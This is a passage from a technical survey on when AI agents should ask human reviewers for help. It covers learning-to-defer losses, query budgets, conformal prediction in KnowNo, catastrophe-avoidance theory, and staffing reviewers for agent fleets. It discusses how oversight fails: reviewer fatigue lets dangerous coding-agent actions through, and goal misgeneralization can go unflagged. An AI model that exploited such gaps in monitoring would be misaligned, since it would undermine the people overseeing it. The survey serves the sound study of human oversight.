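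If the cost of deferring, ℓ_exp, is constant, the loss reduces to Chow's setting. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general form of ℓ_exp, α · 1{the expert is wrong} + β. With α = 100, β = 2, and a cost of 100 for each model error, minimizing the joint loss leads to the cost rule above.

The joint loss is difficult to optimize directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves its decisions the same and then suddenly flips one. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network assigns a probability p to every answer, including "defer", and training minimizes

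−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x)

When the person got a training case wrong, only the first term of the loss remains, so the network learns to give the right answer itself. When the person got it right, the network can also lower its loss by moving probability to "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that, at the optimum, "defer" has the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

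This version has no penalty for asking. If the model is right 95% of the time on some type of case and the person is right 96% of the time, the model defers, even though it should act if the penalty for asking is 2. A designer who leaves out this penalty, β, is therefore likely to get an agent that asks too often.

A fixed uncertainty threshold ignores how likely the reviewer is to be right. If the agent is 80% sure in two cases, and the reviewer would be right 99% of the time in one and 60% in the other, the threshold treats both alike. A system that has learned to defer sends the reviewer only the first.

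Joint training can also let the model specialize in what the person does badly. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials on simulated data with two groups, using a simulated expert who handled one group well and a model too simple to fit both. The jointly trained system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system that trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's.

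In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of specialization. A jointly trained model is worst at the cases it usually defers, and it has to decide those cases itself if the reviewers are unavailable. Alves and colleagues therefore train the model to do its best on every case, including those it is likely to defer. This seems safer for an agent that may have to act without an answer.

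### What changes when the goal is unfamiliar

Learning to defer needs training examples that include the case, the right answer and the person's decision. No such examples exist for an unfamiliar goal.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train a deferral system on fewer human decisions. They used small photographs in ten categories, and crowdworkers had labeled 10,000 of these about fifty times each. They sampled from the labels to simulate an average annotator, who was right about 95.2% of the time, and gave the system the annotator's decisions on 5,000 photographs. A separate model learned from these decisions where the annotator tended to err, then estimated whether the annotator would be right on 50,000 more photographs. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for one that used separate confidence scores. But all the photographs came from the same ten categories.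 With an unfamiliar goal, the model of the reviewer would have to extrapolate beyond its training data, as the agent would, and may be just as unreliable.

Other methods, such as L2D-Pop, adapt to a new reviewer from a few sample decisions, but they do not address unfamiliar goals.

A team could collect the missing decisions by giving reviewers goals that the agent has never seen. In the worked example, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer is wrong less than 3% of the time. To establish that at 95% confidence, the team would need 99 consecutive correct answers, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. The goals would also have to resemble the ones that come up later, which is hard to arrange because nobody knows in advance what those will be.

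The goal may be new to the reviewer too. Mozannar and Sontag note that a person may have information the model lacks, and this may be the best reason to expect a reviewer to do better. Someone who knows why a customer ordered a job can often judge an instruction unlike anything in the agent's training. A reviewer who knows only what the agent's message says has much less of an advantage.

Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, weighted towards difficult cases, and had three language models play reviewers and judge how risky the actions were. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With reviewers like these, the estimate of e_P would depend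 heavily on whose judgment the team treats as correct.

### Limited reviewers and unequal errors

The cost rule considers each case separately, which works only if asking about one case leaves the reviewer just as available for the next. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more question and two agents have raised flags:

| | Agent's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Loss avoided by asking, after the question cost |
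|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 30% | 25% | 30 − 25 − 2 = 3 |
| Goal B | 10% | 1% | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |

Both questions are worth asking, but the reviewer should review goal B. A system that ranks questions by the agent's uncertainty would choose goal A instead, which would avoid less than half as much loss.

Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF to make this choice for a whole team. One model estimates the right answer to each case, and another estimates the probability that each reviewer would be correct. A solver then assigns a batch of cases to the first model and the reviewers to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model learns from one reviewer's decision per case, which is what most organizations have on file. A manager can change the capacities for each shift without retraining DeCCaF.

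DeCCaF gives costlier errors more weight in training. Alves and colleagues tested it on a synthetic dataset, modelled on real bank account applications, in which 1.1% of applications were fraudulent. In the central scenarios, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. Another model first picked out suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The analysts' errors depended on the details of each application.

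DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The table shows costs per 100 applications in one of the central scenarios, with one missed fraud counted as a cost of 1.

| Who decides | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Nobody, every suspicious application is rejected | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Classifier and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Classifier and analysts, assigned by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
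| Classifier and analysts, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Much of the improvement over the classifier alone came from involving the analysts at all, even at random.

DeCCaF beat the earlier method convincingly in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant, the results did not settle whether DeCCaF was better than the earlier method, or even better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the model meant to predict which analysts would be right ranked them worse than chance. This is discouraging for unfamiliar goals, because the model had learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst on the same kind of application.

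DeCCaF also needs a batch of cases to divide up, such as a day's applications. A robot arm that has stopped halfway through a task can't wait until the end of the day, so a fleet of robots would have to use much smaller batches, with fewer cases to choose between.

### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer receives but assumes that the last one gets the same quality of attention as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their system, FALCON, makes the reviewer's accuracy depend on n, the number of cases the reviewer has already handled in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as

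w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_mid)))

w_peak is the highest accuracy and w_base the lowest. k sets how steep the decline is, and n_mid is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between the two. With one of the paper's example curves, in a session of 100 cases, accuracy peaks at 100% after five cases, is still about 96% after 20, and falls to 73% after 60.

The right decision can therefore change during the day. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of error, with the same losses as before. After 20 cases, asking has an expected loss of 4.4 + 2 = 6.4, so the agent should ask. After 60, the expected loss from asking rises to 27.1 + 2 = 29.1, so the agent should act on the same case without asking, or take a safe fallback if it has one.

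Each question also makes the reviewer's later answers slightly worse. Let V(n) be the lowest expected loss the team can achieve over the rest of the session once the reviewer has handled n cases. The cost rule becomes

C × e_A > C × e_P(n) + q + [V(n + 1) − V(n)]

The term in square brackets is the loss from using up attention that later cases may need. It can be negative during the warm-up, when practice improves the reviewer.

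FALCON learns to account for this effect through reinforcement learning, using the current case and the reviewer's workload as inputs. It maximizes accuracy while keeping the share of deferred cases between two limits, rather than penalizing each deferral. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside those limits. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, FALCON handles about 40% of cases itself.

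Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other learning-to-defer methods on four sets of images, including microscope images of colon tissue. They averaged each method's accuracy over all ask rates from 0 to 100%. FALCON beat the best alternative on every set, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. On one set of photographs, they also varied how fast the reviewer tired:

| Reviewer's fatigue | Best other method, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best other method, pattern new | FALCON, pattern new |
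|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when fatigue had a larger effect. When fatigue was slight, no mix of model and reviewer outperformed the stronger of the two working alone, so there was little to gain from carefully choosing which cases to send to the reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the reviewers in these experiments. In one test, they took a curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to simulated decisions about the colon images. They acknowledge that they haven't tested FALCON with people.

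The simulation also makes unfamiliar cases too easy for the reviewer. The chance of a mistake depends only on workload, so a fresh reviewer is as accurate on a baffling image as on a routine one, and both are equally tiring. Real reviewers would probably find unfamiliar goals harder to judge and tire sooner. FALCON shows how to ration a reviewer's attention once the team knows how accuracy declines with workload, but it doesn't show how accurate the reviewer would be on a new goal.

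Turan applied the same idea to approving a coding agent's actions. Letting a forbidden action through carried a penalty of 50, and asking about a harmless one carried a penalty of 1. If the reviewer never made mistakes, asking about almost everything minimized the total penalty. Turan then simulated a reviewer whose reliability was 100% for the first 25 questions and fell by 2 percentage points with each later question, to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of actions, 42% did. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. The percentages are high partly because the actions were deliberately difficult, but the example shows how a rule that ignores fatigue can lead an agent to ask too many questions.

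### Learning from whether help made a difference

Another approach is to measure what happened after people helped. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* does this for a robot exploring tunnels and other rough terrain, where an operator can help by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. Besides deciding whether to ask, the robot's network predicts how much new ground the robot would cover after an intervention and how much it would cover on its own. These predictions correspond roughly to the two sides of the cost rule, and nobody has to label the right answer for each case.

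The training data came from 134 simulated missions. An alert that led to help and progress earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground the robot covered, and one that led to help but no progress lost a point. The reward didn't include a fixed penalty for taking the operator's time, but it penalized the robot for alerting an operator who didn't respond if the robot then made progress without help.

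Progress after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention caused it, because the robot might have freed itself. To check, the team replayed 40 situations in simulation, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help. This directly tests whether a person does better, although the help came from a model based on the behaviour of 27 earlier participants.

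In the final experiment, twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels on objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had stopped moving or exploring for a fixed time. In the third, it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
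|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (NASA-TLX score) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Compared with the fixed rule, the learned policy led to more exploration with fewer interruptions, and participants found the work less demanding. Average recovery time fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant, and participants' trust in the robot was no higher. Most participants were novices, so it is unclear how much experienced operators would benefit.

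This is stronger evidence than the simulations provide, but it comes from a robot whose goal never changed. Getting stuck was easy to measure, and a bad decision usually wasted only time. With an unfamiliar goal, the team may not have a measure of progress to learn from. Like the Minecraft agent's fixed rule, which would miss goal misgeneralization, a policy like this one could miss it too, because an agent can make rapid progress towards the wrong goal.

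## Limiting how many questions the agent may ask

A fleet of agents may ask more questions than its reviewers can answer, even if every question is worth asking. A query budget limits the total. The designer can penalize the agent for each question, choose a target ask rate, or choose an acceptable error rate and use a statistical method to determine when the agent must ask.

### A price for each question

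Vandenhof's *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent one extra action, asking a teacher for advice. The agent can ask in any state, and each request subtracts the same amount from its reward. At each step, it can do what has worked best so far, try something new, or ask the teacher. In tests on a maze and the Atari game Freeway, agents that could ask for advice earned more total reward than standard reinforcement learning agents.

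Each question must carry a penalty because an agent with access to a perfect expert otherwise learns to ask at every step. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in a set of grid worlds and trained agents with many different penalties to see how often each would ask.

The value of an answer is also difficult to calculate, because the answer may help with later decisions too. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that must accept a penalty to see their own reward. Even when the agent's only task is to choose repeatedly among a few slot machines, computing the exact value of seeing the reward is intractable, so designers have to approximate it.

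The effect of a price depends on the other rewards. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant with four of them, where c is the price of a question:

| | The question is needed | The question is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| The robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the question is needed with probability p and the penalty for asking is c, the expected reward is p − c for asking and 1 − 2p for not asking. The robot therefore does better by asking when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. This threshold is 33% when there is no penalty for asking, 40% when the penalty is 0.2, and 50% when it is 0.5. The penalty for failing to ask a needed question is the same whether the robot fetches the wrong cup or turns on the wrong burner.

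A designer can also penalize only unnecessary questions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, the robot earns a point for an unanswered alert if it then stays stuck, so it doesn't learn to stop asking just because the operator was busy.

The timing of the charge also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* distinguishes a fee for submitting a question from a fee for receiving the answer. For a single task, the best policy is to search for the missing fact until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. If the fee is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. This is efficient for the agent, but reviewers may work on questions it has already answered itself.

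A penalty for each question can replace a fixed limit on the number of questions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains an agent to consult a stronger model, with a fixed penalty per consultation. Maximizing success minus the total penalty is a standard way to approximate maximizing success under a limit on consultations. This method is called Lagrangian relaxation. A higher penalty corresponds to a tighter limit.

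The right penalty for asking a question depends on how many questions are worth asking. Suppose the example fleet's reviewers can answer 100 of the 345 daily flags from the earlier calculation. The designer could raise the penalty until only the 100 most valuable questions are worth asking. If twice as many flags of the same kind arrive the next day, 200 questions will be worth asking at that penalty, twice as many as the reviewers can answer.

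A learned policy can also fail specifically on unfamiliar goals. The agent in *Ask Your Advisor* stores the estimated value of consulting for each state in a table. If it reaches a state it never visited in training, it does not ask by default. This may be reasonable when consultations are burdensome and mistakes do little harm, but a safeguard against unfamiliar goals needs to ask by default.

Singi and colleagues' own method, HULA, does not require training a new agent for each penalty for asking. During training, the agent learns to estimate the variance of its return (its total future reward), and after training it asks for help whenever the variance is above a threshold. An agent that will earn either 0 or 10, with equal probability, has a variance of 25, while one that is certain to earn 5 has a variance of 0. The operator can change how often the agent asks by moving the threshold,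 and the agent needs no expert during training. The HULA agent used its questions at least as well as agents that had made thousands of expert calls in training. However, an agent that is certain to fail also has a variance of 0, so it would not ask for help.

### A target ask rate

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learns by copying a person, who takes over the controls when the robot asks. The operator chooses a target α, the share of steps on which the robot should ask, and the system calculates thresholds to match.

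ThriftyDAgger calculates two scores at every step, novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal, with later successes counting for less. The robot asks for help when either score is above its threshold. Each threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of that score over the states the robot has visited, so with α = 1% it is the 99th percentile.

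The risk score is meant to identify moments that are familiar but difficult, such as threading a ring over a peg. The robot takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its planned action is close to the person's. Because this condition is stricter than the one for asking for help, the person is interrupted less often but for longer.

Hoque and colleagues tested the system on a simulated peg task with a target of 1%. Novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. They describe both figures as approximately within the budget, but the total is 1.94%, almost double the target, because the 1% applies to each score separately. After training, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the team removed either score. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, but in only 12 of 20 without the novelty score.

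In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps and played a card-matching game when no robot needed help. The study compared ThriftyDAgger with two older systems in which the robot asks for help, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. In a fourth condition, HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched the robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
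|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Steps spent controlling robots | 234 | 220 | 179 | 198 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 | no game |
| Average idle steps per robot | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 | not reported |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. Participants completed more robot tasks with it than when they watched the robots constantly, probably because it is hard to monitor three robots at once. But they still spent just over half the session controlling robots, even though there were only three. A target ask rate limits how often the robots interrupt people, but not how long each interruption lasts.

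The study was small, and the robots' goal never changed. Among later systems, the Spot robot's learned policy had no target rate for questions, while *PACT* penalizes each question and also sets a hard daily limit, which the system enforces while the robot is working.

Thresholds based on past states keep the ask rate on target only while new states resemble the old ones. In the CoinRun experiment, the ask rate stayed on target after the coin moved, but only because the signals barely changed. If a detector works, its ask rate should rise when unfamiliar goals become more common. Suppose the example fleet has a perfect detector and a target of 60 questions a day. If the share of unfamiliar goals rises from 1% to 3%, the detector will flag 180 goals a day. The operator can let the agents ask about all of them and exceed the target, or hold them to 60 questions and leave 120 unfamiliar goals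 unreviewed.

A daily limit causes problems even on an ordinary day if the detector is imperfect. With 345 flags spread evenly over eight hours, the agents would use up a limit of 60 questions in about 83 minutes. Since 14% of the flags are real, those questions would cover about eight of the day's 60 unfamiliar goals. Spreading the questions over the day would leave some for the afternoon, but they would still cover about eight unfamiliar goals unless the agents could tell which flags were more likely to be real.

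Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the target at night, when fewer operators are available. This is safe only if an agent that can't ask falls back on a safe action. Otherwise, it will act alone at night in situations it would have asked about during the day.

### A guarantee on the error rate

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) starts from the error rate instead. Its system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. The operator chooses an acceptable failure rate ε, and the method finds a threshold that keeps failures at or below ε if its assumptions hold.

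One of their examples is a robot that receives the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles it as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, the team has collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
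3. The team sorts the 400 scores and takes the one in position (400 + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With ε = 15%, this is the 341st. Call its value q̂.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If q̂ is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. When the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain and the robot asks. When the model gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

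The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions among them. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or 85%, and in those cases the robot keeps the right option. This works even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the method compensates by keeping more options. Ren and colleagues also adjust the threshold slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples a team might collect. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step.

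"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a fixed level. For a fair comparison, Simple Set was tuned to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

| Robot task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
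| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of runs |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of runs |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked often. If the example fleet asked about 67% of its goals, the reviewers would receive 4,020 questions a day, or one every seven seconds. A real fleet would probably ask less, since the team deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. An operator who chooses the error rate can't also choose the ask rate. When the team replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, an older model, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the ask rate rose to 86%.

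The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. For example, if the right option is missing from the list, the person has to notice and stop the robot.

### Why the guarantee lapses for unfamiliar goals

The argument about ranks holds only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration examples. The examples are unlikely to cover an unfamiliar goal, so its score could fall anywhere. If the model gives 95% to a wrong option, only that option remains, and the robot carries it out without asking. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", helps only if the model gives it enough probability.

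The guarantee is an average over all goals, so including a realistic number of unfamiliar goals among the examples doesn't solve this. Suppose the example fleet has a guaranteed failure rate of at most 5%, which allows 300 failures among its 6,000 daily goals. The fleet could fail at all 60 unfamiliar goals and still meet the guarantee, as long as it failed at no more than 240 of the 5,940 familiar ones.

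A team could calibrate separately on the unfamiliar goals that its fleet has already met. For a failure rate of 5%, the formula works with as few as 19 examples, though with so few the robot would keep almost every option and ask almost every time. The larger problem is that the guarantee would apply only if future unfamiliar goals resembled past ones. They might if the fleet keeps meeting the same kinds of new goals, but a completely new kind would still be outside the guarantee.

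### Asking a mentor about irreversible actions

The theory of Plaut and colleagues requires a way to measure how similar new cases are to old ones, but it doesn't require both to come from the same source.

In their model, an agent takes T steps. At each step it observes the state and may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent never observes its rewards, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when both start from the same state.

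An assumption called local generalization lets the agent apply an old answer to a new state. If the agent uses the mentor's action from state s′ in state s, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × ‖s − s′‖, where L is a constant and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, an old answer adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, even under this assumption, an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run in the worst case. Their proof treats states as points on a line divided into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another.

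Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L = 1. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that is highest in the middle of a section, at 1 in 20,000, and falls to zero at the edges. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions has answers for at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses wrongly in half of the others, it has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

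To rule out such cases, the theory also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm asks the mentor questions at random, with a fixed probability at each step, and uses the answers to learn which rule in the family the mentor follows. It also asks when the current state is unfamiliar, meaning that it is more than a distance ε from every earlier unfamiliar state in which the mentor chose the action that the agent now plans to take.

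The proof has three main steps:

1. The random questions limit how many times the agent's planned action differs from the mentor's.
2. The check for unfamiliar states limits the damage from each such mistake to L × ε. Multiplying this by the number of mistakes gives a limit on the total extra risk of catastrophe, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.
3. A catastrophe on the first step could ruin all T steps, so the regret is at most about T times this extra risk. Because the extra risk shrinks, the regret grows more slowly than T.

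The current version of the theorem gives these bounds:

regret = O( L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + σ⁺) )

questions = O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + σ⁺ + E[diam(s)ⁿ]) )

O(…) means "at most a constant times". n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and diam(s) is the largest distance between any two states the agent meets. σ measures how spread out the possible next states are, and σ⁺ is 1/σ, or 0 if σ = 0. d measures the complexity of the family of rules. If σ is greater than 0, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the family can produce every combination of two actions. If σ is 0, an adversary may choose the states, and d has to be the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure.

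The 2024 paper proved only that an agent could avoid catastrophe, and left open whether it could also earn a high reward while asking few questions.

### Putting numbers into the bound

The bounds contain unknown constants, but the algorithm asks a random question with probability exactly T^(−1/(2n+2)). It also asks about unfamiliar states, so the table gives a minimum ask rate.

| Dimensions (n) | Random questions in a run of a million steps | Length of run for a 1% rate of random questions |
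|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% of steps | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions because the agent needs an earlier answer near every state it might meet. To have one within about 0.1 of every point, it needs roughly ten answers on a line of length 1, a hundred in a square with sides of length 1, and ten billion in the ten-dimensional equivalent. Even ten numbers are very few for describing a robot's surroundings.

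The bound on the number of questions has improved, though. In the 2024 paper, it grew as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the ask rate took about four trillion times as many steps, compared with four million now. Plaut and colleagues still describe the current growth as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. But their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that an initial set of recordings, which most real agents have, could significantly reduce the number of questions.

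### What the theorem assumes about the mentor and the distance

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the theorem compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy. But an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is only 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use the agent for an application where no mentor is almost always safe.

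The mentor also follows a fixed rule, so it always gives the same answer in the same state. A team of reviewers with different attitudes to risk isn't this consistent, and neither is a single reviewer whose accuracy falls during a session. The mentor's answer always arrives before the agent has to act, however many questions the agent has asked. In a real fleet, questions can queue, and the situation may have changed by the time a reviewer answers.

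The distance measure is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy. The agent doesn't need to know L or understand how the states are encoded, but it must be able to find the distance to the nearest earlier answer. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to place the two far apart.

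For a goal-conditioned agent, the state has to include the goal, since the right action depends on it. The added dimensions increase the number of questions the agent asks. If the distance measure places a new goal close to a familiar one, the agent won't ask about it, and the limit on the damage from each mistake no longer holds.

### Sharing answers across a fleet

Reviewers can end up repeating a lot of work even when every agent stays within its question budget. Suppose a warehouse introduces a new kind of package, and all 200 agents in the example fleet meet it within a week. If each agent learns only from the answers it receives, the reviewers may answer the same question 200 times, once per agent. If the agents share answers, the reviewers answer it once, plus any repeats that arrive before the first answer.

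Plaut and colleagues study a single agent, but their algorithm allows a rough estimate of how many questions a group of agents could avoid by sharing answers. Their proof about avoiding catastrophe allows states to arrive in any order, so 200 agents that act in turn and share every answer immediately can count as one agent taking 200 times as many steps. Sharing then cuts the number of random questions by a factor of 200^(1/(2n+2)), a reduction of 73% when n = 1 but only 21% when n = 10.

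The saving is small because the algorithm reduces ε as the total number of steps grows, so the agents need closer matches before they rely on an old answer. In return, the bound on the fleet's total extra risk becomes smaller by a factor of roughly 200 or more. If the designer keeps ε fixed, the reviewers are the main beneficiaries, because they have to provide one set of answers about unfamiliar states instead of 200.

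Sharing answers also spreads mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of answering the question about the new package wrongly. If all 200 agents ask separately, about ten will get a wrong answer. If they share one answer, there is a 5% chance that all 200 will get a wrong answer, and otherwise none will. The average number of wrong agents is the same, but 200 simultaneous mistakes may do much more damage than ten, and there are no conflicting answers to reveal the error.

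As a precaution, a second reviewer could confirm an answer before the agents share it. This takes two answers instead of 200. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, it cuts the chance of sharing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question from 5% to 0.25%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people who read the same misleading message from an agent may well make the same mistake.

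## Staffing reviewers for many agents at once

Sharing answers saves reviewers from repeating themselves, but every new question still needs a person, so the operator of a fleet has to decide how many reviewers to put on duty. With too few, questions queue, and an answer that would have prevented harm may arrive after the agent has acted.

### How many machines one person can attend to

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can attend to the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on commanding swarms of military robots, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003, and gives the formula

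fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT (neglect time) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and IT (interaction time) is how long a person needs to attend to the robot. A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10, because the person can attend to nine others before it needs help again.

Designers still use the measure. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, divides the average interval between a drone's demands for attention by the interaction time. This is the same formula if the interval is measured from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. In pilot studies, each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, replan its route or steer it by hand. Steering by hand took about 38 seconds, including five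 for the pilot to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The main study used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

Measured fan-outs are mostly low and depend heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early user studies with simulated robots, in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't.

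Dividing a person's attention can also worsen the results. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided robots that had to move objects in cluttered scenes. Guiding four robots at once cut the operator's time for 20 scenes from a maximum of 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often.

The fan-out of the example fleet looks much better. With the detector that sends 345 questions a day, each of the 200 agents asks about once every 278 minutes. If a reviewer needs four minutes to read a question and decide, the fan-out is 278/4, or about 70 agents. The fleet then needs 200/70, or about 2.9 reviewers, so three should be enough if the agents take turns asking. When two ask at once, one has to wait, and the formula doesn't show for how long.

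### Allotting few people to many robots

If several robots need help at once, somebody has to choose which to help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for fleets in which all the robots run the same policy and learn from the help they receive. Earlier methods, including ThriftyDAgger, described above, had mostly dealt with one robot and one person.

Fleet-DAgger reassigns people at every time step:

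1. It gives each robot a priority score and sorts the robots by score.
2. A person who is already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has a high priority.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

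Which robots people help first depends on the score. Hoque and colleagues' version puts robots that can't continue first, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then those likely to get stuck soon. But for an initial period, the system leaves fallen robots where they are, because people can improve the shared policy more by demonstrating the task to robots that are still running.

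The team evaluated each method by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots, the proposed method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the four comparison methods. The method was also tested on four real robot arms with two remote operators.

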